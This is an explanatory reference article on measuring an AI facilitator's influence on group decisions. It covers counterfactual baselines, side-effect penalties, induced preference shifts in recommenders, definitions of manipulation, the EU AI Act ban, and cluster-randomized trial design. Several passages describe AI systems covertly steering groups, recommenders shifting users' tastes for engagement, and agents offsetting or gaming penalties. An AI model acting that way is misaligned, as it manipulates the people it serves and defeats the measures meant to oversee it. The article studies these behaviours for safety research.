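# Measuring how much an AI changed a group's decision

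## What does it mean to say that an AI changed a group's decision?

Work teams, committees and citizens' assemblies have begun to use large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) in their meetings. The model may write the briefing that members read beforehand, summarise what they say, or act as *facilitator*, a person or AI that manages a group's discussion without having a vote. Since the model cannot vote, it can affect the outcome only by influencing the people who can. Researchers measure that effect in experiments on live groups, and counting votes before and after is not enough to measure it.

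An AI's *influence* on a group's decision is the difference between what the group decides with the AI and what it would have decided under a stated alternative. Influence need not be intended or harmful. *Steering* is influence that favours one option over another, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose an AI chairs a hundred committees, and because of it ten switch from yes to no and ten others switch from no to yes. The AI has influenced twenty decisions, but across the hundred committees it has not steered toward either answer.

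### How an AI without a vote acts on a group

People who chair meetings had this kind of power long before AI. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how groups with many options usually narrow them down first, through a committee report, by common consent or at the chairman's discretion. Whoever does the narrowing influences the decision in a way that the vote count does not record. In the 1970s, a large flying club had to settle the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet at one meeting, by majority vote, and some of its members were researchers who had a chance to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of that episode. It concluded that, within a range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision, though the researchers did not yet know how wide that range was.

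An AI that briefs or chairs a group can influence its decision in the same way and in a few others. A *channel* is a route by which the AI acts on the group, and there are three to track.

*Framing* is how the AI words things. By the usual definition, which *Framing Matters* (2026) repeats, a framing effect occurs when a difference in presentation alters people's judgment without changing the underlying facts. For example, "the plan keeps 30 of the town's 40 bus routes" and "the plan scraps 10 of the town's 40 bus routes" describe the same plan. An AI can change the framing of a source when summarising it, even if nobody asks it to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four language models on summaries of media interviews and product reviews. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5 to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. These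 were older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

The *choice of information* is what the AI shows the group and what it leaves out. An AI makes this choice whenever it writes a summary, because every summary leaves something out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise large sets of opinions, varying how many opinions went in, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. A member who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice, because an AI summary can be fluent and plausible and still change its readers' decisions, as *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) notes, citing earlier work.

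*Timing* is when the AI speaks or calls for a decision. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams with an AI assistant, reports that earlier access changed how much the teams later relied on the assistant and what they asked it to do. A panel of language models that judged the teams' output detected the overall effect of having the AI but missed the effect of when it arrived, so using one AI to measure another's influence may miss some of that influence.

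In practice the channels overlap. An AI that opens a meeting with a warmly worded summary of one side's case uses all of them in one message.

### The case nobody observes

Any claim that the AI changed the decision rests on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Statisticians describe counterfactuals using *potential outcomes*, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed into a general account of cause and effect in the 1970s.

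Take one group and let Y stand for whatever the researcher measures about it, say the number of votes for a plan. The group has one value of Y if the AI takes part and another value if it does not. Both are potential outcomes, and the AI's influence is the gap between them:

Influence = Y(with AI) − Y(baseline)

The *baseline* is the alternative situation with which researchers compare the AI's presence or behaviour. A group makes a given decision in only one of the two situations, so researchers never observe the other outcome. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and illustrated it with a schoolchild who can spend the year on a new arithmetic course or on the standard one. The child ends the year with a test score from only one course, so nobody can calculate the difference between the two.

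Holland points out that even flicking a light switch on and off to see what it does assumes that the room is in the same state both times. That assumption is usually safe for a lamp, but it fails for a group, because members who have heard the AI's summary cannot go back to not having heard it. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It collected people's judgments, after a group chat, about when a message from an AI would have been appropriate. Those judgments cannot establish that the message would have improved the discussion, because a live message may alter everything that comes after it.

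Every estimate therefore needs a substitute for the missing case, which is what the group would have done without the AI. One option is to assume it, for example by supposing that without the AI the group's opinion would have been the same after the meeting as before. The other option, which Holland called the statistical solution, is to study many groups instead of one. The experimenter randomly assigns each group to work with or without the AI. Each condition is an *arm* of the experiment, and the average of the groups without the AI is used as an estimate of what the groups with it would have done without it.

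This gives only an average effect. If the AI pushes half the groups toward one option and the rest equally far toward another, the average effect is zero even though every group moved.

Groups add a further complication because their members talk to one another. An AI's message to one member may change what that member says, and therefore how another member votes. Statisticians call it *interference* when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome. *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2018) works out potential outcomes for university students in four-person dormitory rooms by assuming that roommates may affect one another but students in separate rooms do not. By the same reasoning, it is natural to give an AI to, or withhold it from, whole groups rather than individual members, but this also creates design problems.

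Holland also insisted that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so an AI has an effect only relative to some alternative. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people in 391 small groups held discussions, and some of them first reflected on the issue with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot improved the quality of the discussion by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores) compared with no reflection, and by 0.27 compared with unaided reflection. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. They are close, which suggests that unaided reflection did little for these discussions and that the choice of baseline hardly mattered here, though it will matter more in some other cases.

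### Opinions, votes and decisions

The formula does not specify what Y stands for. In a group, Y can be the members' individual opinions, the distribution of votes or money over the options, or the final decision. People switch between these without noticing, but a change in one does not always come with a change in another.

Members of a group can change their minds without changing how many support each option. If six members switch from A to B and six others switch from B to A, the totals stay the same even though twelve people changed their minds. The totals also stay the same when a member still backs A but now only barely prefers it.

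The distribution of votes can change even when no one's opinion does. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) analyses a theoretical case in which voters tick every option they approve of and judge later options against the ones they saw early, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Listing the options in a different order can then change the ballots, and sometimes the group's decision, while preferences stay the same. The distribution can also change without affecting the decision, since a plan whose support rises from 52 votes out of 99 to 70 wins in both cases.

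A group's decision can change even if no member's preferences do. Say three equal blocs on a town council are choosing between a park, a pool and a library. The first bloc ranks the options park, pool, library; the second ranks them pool, library, park; and the third ranks them library, park, pool. The council votes on two options at a time, and the winner faces the remaining option. If the chair starts with park against pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. If the chair starts with pool against library, the pool wins and then loses to the park. The chair therefore determines the winner by choosing the order of the votes, and an AI chair could do so by accident.

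Experiments with real groups show some of the same gaps. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five people chose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each member received facts that favoured the wrong city, and a group could see which city was best only by pooling its facts. Each group had no facilitator, a single message urging members to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or an LLM facilitator (GPT-4o, an older model by now). Groups with the LLM brought up 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups with no facilitator. Yet only 23% of them chose the best city, against 31% of groups with no facilitator, and the differences among the four arms were small enough to be chance. The AI clearly changed the discussion, but if it also changed the decisions, the effect was too small to detect with about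 70 groups per arm.

In the larger of the two studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities, sometimes with an LLM facilitator and sometimes without. The main question was whether the facilitator brought members closer to agreement, and it did not do so significantly. But the share that went to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator that followed a list of principles for good discussion, and 3.8 points lower with one that mainly summarised, than with no facilitator. Neither facilitator had the job of judging charities. The researchers' explanation, based on the transcripts, is that the facilitators kept restating the splits that members proposed, including the odd ones, which made an outlying proposal look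 more like a serious candidate.

This is the clearest case so far of an AI changing how a group allocated money without a detected effect on the headline measure. Parisi and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance and call it exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave eighteen possible comparisons. The reported p-values, below 0.001, would remain significant after correcting for that number, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a repeat with the prediction written down beforehand would be stronger evidence. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites both experiments for the view that LLM facilitation "rarely improves consensus" while "quietly steering outcomes". Only the charity study supports the claim about steering, because Alsobay and colleagues detected no difference in what their groups chose.

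Most participants in the charity study also preferred having a facilitator. This preference reflects how the process felt, and Parisi and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from what the groups decided.

### An invented assembly

In this invented example, an assembly of 99 members, seated at 11 tables of 9, must choose between plan A and plan B. All 99 vote together, and 50 votes win. Before any discussion, 54 members support A. Suppose the assembly could hold its discussion three times from this starting point, which no real assembly can do: once without an AI, once with a human facilitator at each table, and once with an AI facilitator at each table. Support for A ends at 47, 50 and 52 members, respectively.

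| Situation | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner | AI's effect on A, with this as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 54 | 45 | A | 52 − 54 = −2 |
| After discussion, no AI | 47 | 52 | B | 52 − 47 = +5 |
| After discussion, human facilitator | 50 | 49 | A | 52 − 50 = +2 |
| After discussion, AI facilitator | 52 | 47 | A | |

Depending on which row is the baseline, the AI took two votes from plan A, added five, or added two, and the arithmetic is right in each case. Whether the AI changed the winner also depends on the row. Plan B would have won without the AI, but plan A was ahead before the discussion and would have won narrowly with human facilitators.

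In the example, discussion without the AI would have reduced support for plan A by seven votes, from 54 to 47. Support after the real meeting was 52, so the AI raised it by five votes compared with discussion alone. Someone who attended the meeting would know only the 54 and the 52, and would probably conclude that the AI had hurt plan A a little, because they would assume that support would have stayed at 54 without it. Human facilitators would have raised support by three votes compared with discussion alone, so the AI's advantage over them is only two votes.

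None of these figures measures how many people the AI moved. A gain of five votes may mean that five members ended up on a different side, or that twenty went one way and fifteen the other.

The baselines also suit different questions. An assembly that could never pay for human facilitators will want the +5, while one that is thinking of replacing its facilitators will want the +2. People disagree about whether any baseline is neutral. In a real case, the 47 and the 50 would also be estimates, and an error of three votes in the 47 would be enough to change the conclusion from "the AI changed the winner" to "A would have won anyway". The rest of this reference discusses which of these numbers to believe, and why.

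## How have researchers defined influence against a counterfactual?

The assembly example gave three different answers (−2, +5 and +2) because it used three baselines. AI safety researchers have had to choose between similar baselines. They want an AI agent to carry out a task without causing needless changes, so they have to define which changes count as caused by the agent. Their definitions are precise enough to apply to the assembly, and each of the simple ones would reward a facilitator for something nobody wants.

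### Penalising an AI for its side effects

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose the actions that earn more of it. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

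Total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the real state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the distance measure as separate choices because each can go wrong on its own.

For the assembly, let the state be the number of members who support plan A, and let d be the gap between that number and the baseline, ignoring its sign. Assume for now that a silent AI has the same effect as no AI. A facilitator would then face these penalties at the final vote:

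| What the facilitator does | Final votes for A | Penalty if the baseline is the starting state (54) | Penalty if the baseline is inaction from the outset (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone from leaving plan A | 54 | 0 | 7 |
| Acts as in the real meeting | 52 | 2 | 5 |
| Stays silent | 47 | 7 | 0 |

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. It works when only the agent can change the world. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish, but with a starting-state penalty it takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be irreversible.

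In the assembly, the silent facilitator gets the largest penalty, although the seven members who stopped supporting plan A changed their minds on their own. A facilitator can avoid the penalty only by stopping people from changing their minds, for example by cutting off the case for plan B or calling the vote early. Anyone who judges a facilitator by how little opinion changed during the meeting makes the same mistake.

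With *inaction from the outset*, the baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never done anything. The silent facilitator correctly gets no penalty. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

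A facilitator could do something similar. Suppose five members are about to abandon plan A because they have misread its cost, and the facilitator earns a reward for correcting them. Support is now five votes above the baseline, so the facilitator is penalized until it talks those five members out of plan A by some other means. The final count is 47, the same as without the AI. An experiment that compared only final votes would show no influence, though the facilitator had changed five people's minds twice.

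Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that offsetting is sometimes desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. Likewise, a facilitator that issues a lopsided summary should correct it. They conclude that existing baselines either allow both desirable and undesirable offsetting or discourage both, and that the field needs a new baseline.

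*Stepwise inaction*, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Turner and others, compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it happens, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. However, the measure can miss delayed effects. Suppose that at 10:00 the facilitator leaves plan B's main saving out of a summary. Nobody changes sides immediately, so the count is the same as if the facilitator had skipped the summary. Over the next hour, the omission leads five members who would have left plan A to stay with it. At 11:00, the comparison removes only the facilitator's latest message, so both versions of the meeting include the omission and the measured effect is again zero.

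Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens next. From the real state and from the baseline state, they run the world forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the two futures. In the assembly, let Vₖ be the votes plan A would get if the facilitator sent its first k messages and then stayed silent until the ballot. The effect of message k is Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁. If the facilitator sends 40 messages, V₀ is 47 and V₄₀ is 52, and when the 40 effects are added up everything in between cancels:

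(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₄₀ − V₃₉) = V₄₀ − V₀ = 52 − 47 = +5

Adding up a stepwise measure through to the ballot gives the same total as a comparison with inaction from the outset, provided that the measure keeps the signs. Without signs, the total also includes pushes that cancelled out, so a facilitator that moved five members one way and then back would score 10 instead of 0. Slow drift is hard to catch because each step is small. A shift of five votes over 40 messages averages an eighth of a vote per message, which a test of any single message is unlikely to detect.

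The simulation has to run long enough because, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency*, effects that arrive after the simulated window are not penalized. Both they and Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing can be harmful, since a self-driving car that stops steering will crash. If a facilitator that has been calling on speakers all morning suddenly falls silent, its table may be confused, and that confused table would be the baseline for its next message. A silent AI is also not quite the same as no AI, because members may wait for it to speak.

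The measure of distance can fail too. One simple measure checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes return impossible. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which averages over all possible states how much harder each has become to reach. In their tests on small grid worlds, this measure combined with the stepwise baseline avoided all three problems they had looked for: blocking other people's changes, offsetting, and treating large and small damage alike. For a group, recording only whether the winner changed similarly ignores the size of the change. Relative reachability would also register changes that vote counts leave out. If a chair drops "amend plan A" from the agenda, fewer outcomes remain open, even if support for plan A is unchanged.

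### Natural shifts in preferences

People change their minds even without an AI's influence, so a fair baseline has to account for those changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to build such a baseline for recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees next. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy.

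The researchers start with records of what users saw and what they picked. They assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train a neural network to infer the preferences behind each user's picks. They can then simulate how the same users would respond to a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. At each step, the network predicts a user's preferences, the simulated user picks an item, and the pick joins the user's history.

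To judge the predicted shifts, Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, changes that they are willing to trust, and flag whatever strays far from them. One candidate is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is the *natural preference shift*, the change that would have happened if the recommender had shown items at random. They offer it as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

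D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(recommender) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

where xₜ is the item the user picked at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences, their product is how much a person with those preferences values the item, and E is the average over possible outcomes. D is large when people value what they picked but would not have valued it had their preferences developed in the safe way.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But when they scored the same picks by the preferences users would have had with the random recommender, the long-term recommender got −1.09 and the short-sighted one 2.01. Adding both safe-shift scores to the long-term recommender's training goal cut its engagement to 5.28 and raised its score on those preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. The researchers designed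 the simulation to reward shifting preferences. The results therefore show that the method can detect a shift when there is one, but not how large such shifts are on real platforms.

The figures above use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the long-term recommender's D from the natural shift was 3.53 (5.58 − 2.05), while the true value was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09). The network still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it underestimated the long-term recommender's influence by more than half, which is worrying for anyone who plans to simulate the missing case.

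In the assembly, the initial preferences are the 54 votes before discussion. The counterpart of a random recommender might be a facilitator that calls on speakers by lot and repeats comments chosen at random. Suppose this random facilitator would leave support at 47, the same as having no AI. Carroll and colleagues combined their two safe shifts with equal weight, as a hedge against choosing the wrong one. If an AI facilitator's penalty were the final count's distance from 54 plus its distance from 47, the penalty would be 7 for every count from 47 to 54. The winner changes at 50, so the facilitator could choose either plan without increasing its penalty. Hedging between baselines therefore does little good when they disagree about which plan should have won.

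Random choices also influence a group, because a facilitator that repeats comments at random will mostly repeat comments from the people who talk most. There is a separate dispute over whether any such baseline can be neutral.

### Removing the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt took a different approach, changing what an agent stands to gain from influencing people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), they call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify which of its states are good and easy to cause harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

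Suppose the assembly's facilitator earns its reward from the satisfaction scores that members give after the meeting. Its messages can raise those scores directly, by giving everyone a turn and finishing on time. They can also raise them by way of members' opinions, because people who end up agreeing with the majority go home happier. The facilitator therefore gains from producing agreement, whether or not the agreement is well founded. A *path-specific objective* keeps the direct path and removes the one through opinions. In training, each possible message a gets the score

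U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the reward, ā is a default action such as staying silent, and Z_ā is the set of opinions that members would have held after the default. In the assembly, those are the opinions that lead to 47 votes for plan A. Talking five more members into supporting plan A earns the facilitator nothing, because the calculation assumes that they were never persuaded.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but someone is standing in the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific agent takes the long route, because it calculates the value of the short route as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route.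 It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to cause them.

The mathematical guarantee is that an agent's best policy includes no incentive to control the delicate state if no causal path runs from the agent's action through that state to its reward. Opinions may still shift as a side effect. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

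A facilitator with nothing to gain from either plan could therefore still produce the five extra votes. Perhaps members like short summaries, and plan B's case takes longer to explain. The charity experiment described earlier may be a real example of this.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing an agent's incentive to change the delicate state makes the agent safe only if that state is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. Stability seems a riskier assumption for a group of nine people who hear one summariser all day and have no other summary to compare.

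The objective also needs a value for Z_ā. When an agent acts more than once, experiments alone cannot identify a path-specific effect, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation or further assumptions. If the simulated 47 is wrong, the training has used the wrong opinions. Separating the effects of framing, choice of information and timing raises a related difficulty.

### When influence is manipulation

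None of these definitions settles whether the facilitator manipulated the assembly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas. The right-hand column below shows what might count as evidence of each in the assembly.

| Dimension | Meaning | Possible evidence in the assembly |
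|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training | The training reward includes satisfaction scores, which rise when members agree |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how its actions serve some objective | When members ignore one hint in favour of plan A, the facilitator finds another |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Members believe that the summaries cover every argument |
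| Harm | People end up worse off | Plan A serves the members worse than plan B would have |

If plan A gets 52 votes with the AI facilitator and 47 without it, the five extra votes don't show whether the facilitator manipulated the group. Perhaps it read out the published costs of both plans, everyone knew why, and five members who would have left plan A stayed with it. Or perhaps it dropped plan B's best argument from every summary. Manipulation can also leave no difference in the vote, because it may fail or its effects may cancel out across tables. The difference in votes measures the size of the influence, and identifying the kind of influence takes other evidence.

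Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that any significant change in someone's preferences is manipulation. A news recommender that keeps its readers well informed changes their beliefs, and a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it did not change what the student believes. They also recognise that if people would have become more polarised without the system, a baseline of how they would have changed naturally treats that polarisation as safe.

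Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does. In their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, disagree, arguing that a guilt trip can be manipulation even when people know exactly what is being done to them. For a facilitator, the line between hidden and open influence is blurry. Labeling a summary as AI-written removes some of the covertness, but members still can't learn from the label what the summary left out.

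Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they would welcome and afterwards whether they approve of the change. This would suit an assembly well, but members could give a useful answer only if someone had first estimated the five votes and told them the estimate.

### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act includes a counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited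 practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

The wording above comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. According to the guidelines, the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met: someone places the system on the market or uses it, the system uses one of the banned techniques, the technique distorts a decision, and significant harm follows or is likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the article means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

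The article says "otherwise" without naming a baseline. The guidelines describe decisions that people would not normally have made if they had not been subjected to the technique. That suggests comparing the real meeting with the same meeting minus the technique, which may still include an AI facilitator. None of the assembly's three baselines quite matches this. Suppose the facilitator used a deceptive technique, and support for plan A would have been 51 with an honest AI facilitator. Plan A then wins with or without the deception, although plan B would have won with no AI at all. One member did vote differently because of the deception. That may be enough to meet the condition if "a decision" means each member's vote, but the deception did not change the assembly's choice.

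The law requires less proof of the counterfactual than a statistician would. The European Commission requires a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distortion. It also points to EU consumer law as a guide, under which a practice need only be likely to affect consumers' decisions. A regulator would not need to run the assembly again without the technique. The technique, the impairment and the harm are likely to be harder to show, and a real experiment that found five extra votes would not establish any of them.

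A distorting effect is enough for the ban to apply, even if nobody intended it. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' work on manipulation to support the point that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, whatever its provider wanted. They exempt manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely. The facilitator whose short summaries happen to favour plan A would probably be exempt. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which is closer to Franklin and colleagues' view of manipulation than to the view that it has to be hidden.

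Franklin and colleagues' main objection to the European Parliament's June 2023 draft was that it covered the distortion of behaviour but not of preferences. It therefore missed systems that change what people want now and affect what they do much later. The objection still applies to much of the wording in the guidelines. The Commission's reading partly addresses it by counting effects on how people form opinions and beliefs as part of impairing their decisions, but the article still requires a decision. If the facilitator leaves members warmer toward plan A without changing any votes, and the assembly votes on an extension of the plan a year later, a regulator would have to trace that later vote back to the first meeting. The stepwise baseline has the same problem with delayed effects, but here no one can simulate the year in between.

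## How do you run an experiment when group members influence each other?

A regulator can rely on a plausible causal link, but a researcher who wants to measure the AI's influence needs a randomized trial. The standard analysis of such trials assumes that participants do not affect one another. This conflicts with the purpose of a group discussion, which is for participants to influence each other.

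### Why the ordinary trial fails in a discussion

Group members pass on what the AI has told them as soon as they speak, so an experiment on a group can't assume that there is no interference, meaning that one member's treatment doesn't affect the others. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can safely assume this because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's blood pressure.

Interference gives each person more potential outcomes. A patient in the drug trial has two, but a member of a group of n people has 2ⁿ, one for each way of assigning the treatment within the group (Vazquez-Bare, 2019, *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*). In a group of nine, that makes 512. An experiment on 200 groups of ten would have 2,000 people from whom to estimate 1,024 averages. The usual solution is to assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own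 treatment and how many other members are treated, not which ones. This reduces the 512 to 18. The assumption is doubtful for a discussion, since briefing the most talkative member probably has more effect than briefing the quietest.

Researchers who ignore interference can get the size of an effect badly wrong, in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee with AI access who passes AI-generated templates to colleagues who don't have access. The colleagues improve, the gap between the two arms narrows, and the AI looks less useful than it is. People who know they have been denied the AI may also get discouraged and try less hard, which widens the gap.

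### Randomizing whole groups

The simplest remedy is *cluster randomization*, in which the experimenter assigns whole groups, not individuals, to the arms. Every member of a table then has the AI or no member does, and the effect is

Effect = (average outcome at AI tables) − (average outcome at other tables)

Comparing tables that used the AI with tables that didn't captures all of the AI's effects, including what members said to each other because of it. The comparison still assumes that tables do not affect one another, which is false if members swap notes over lunch or if each table reports to the full assembly.

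The price is a loss of information. People who have spent a day talking to each other tend to end up with similar opinions, so the ninth member of a table reveals less than a ninth stranger would. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variation that lies between groups:

ICC = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

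The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering raises the number of people an experiment needs. For groups of m people,

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With tables of nine and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6. The assembly's 99 members therefore provide as much information as 99 / 2.6, or about 38, independent people.

| ICC | Design effect at tables of 9 | Independent people that 99 members are worth |
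|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most ICCs lie between 0 and 0.2, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a usual range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Deliberating groups may well have higher ICCs, as one of the reanalyses below suggests.

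Recruiting more groups recovers much more of the lost information than making each group larger. As the group size m grows, the number of independent people a group is worth approaches 1 / ICC. With an ICC of 0.2, even a group of a hundred is worth fewer than five independent people.

Based on these figures, an experiment on separate tables would need about 8,000 people, or 80 assemblies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the assembly's five extra votes for plan A (52 against 47). With independent people, it would take about 1,530 per arm, but the design effect raises this to about 4,000 per arm.

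The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance may have thrown off an estimate, can treat people as independent only if the groups formed at random and members do not affect one another, according to *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026). If the groups existed beforehand or members affect one another, researchers must use *clustered* standard errors, which they calculate from the differences between groups. Seating people at random and then giving some tables the AI therefore doesn't remove the need to cluster if people at a table influence each other. Researchers have disagreed about when clustering is needed, because one could argue that each person counts separately when chance placed every individual.

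A common rule of thumb is to cluster standard errors at the level of randomization. Fu and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because a person's outcome may depend on other group members as well as on that person's own assignment. They recommend clustering by group as the default in any experiment where people interact.

In simulations with 400 people in random groups of four who affected one another, 95% confidence intervals that treated people as independent contained the true effect 84% of the time. Clustered intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

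Fu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Mendelberg and others, in which 94 groups of five discussed how to redistribute income, some deciding by majority vote and some unanimously. The ICCs for women's speaking time and for how often women raised care issues, such as bringing up children, ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. The experimenters had formed the groups at random, so members did not start out alike, and Fu and colleagues attribute the resemblance within groups to the discussion. The original study had found that the effect of majority rule depended on the number of women in the group. Clustering raised the standard error of that estimate by 23%, which the original researchers had already allowed for. For groups with three women, whether the effect is significant at the 5% level depends on which standard error is used.

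Their second reanalysis covers Colombian car-parts firms, some of which received management advice in groups of two to eight. The original study had treated each firm as independent. Clustering by advice group raised the standard error of the estimated gain in the firms' overall management score during the programme from 1.66 to 1.94, but the 12-point gain remained clearly significant. Researchers can use the same method when they similarly compare groups that have an AI with people who answer alone, treating each group as one cluster and each person who answers alone as a cluster of one.

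With random seating, the experiment estimates the AI's effect on an assembly member averaged over every table they could have joined, with about 157 billion possible sets of eight other people. An experiment on existing committees estimates its effect on those committees, whose members already know each other's views. Fu and colleagues point out that many small groups provide more independent clusters than a few large ones, but that the interaction in them may be more intense. Results from the groups of three that Parisi and colleagues used may therefore not carry over to tables of nine.

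### One decision per group

So far the outcome has been each member's opinion or vote. If the outcome is the group's decision, each group provides one data point, however many members it has. This case is the bottom row of the table above, where the ICC is 1 because everyone in a group shares the same decision. The assembly's 99 members vote together, so they provide one data point.

Suppose that half of all groups choose plan A without the AI and that researchers want to know whether the AI changes this proportion. They usually plan for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a change of a given size if it is real, and for a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no change. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions choosing A in the two arms, the number of groups needed per arm is roughly

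n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a move from 50% to 60%, n is 385. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388.

| Proportion choosing A, without and with the AI | Groups needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
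| 50% and 73% | about 70 |

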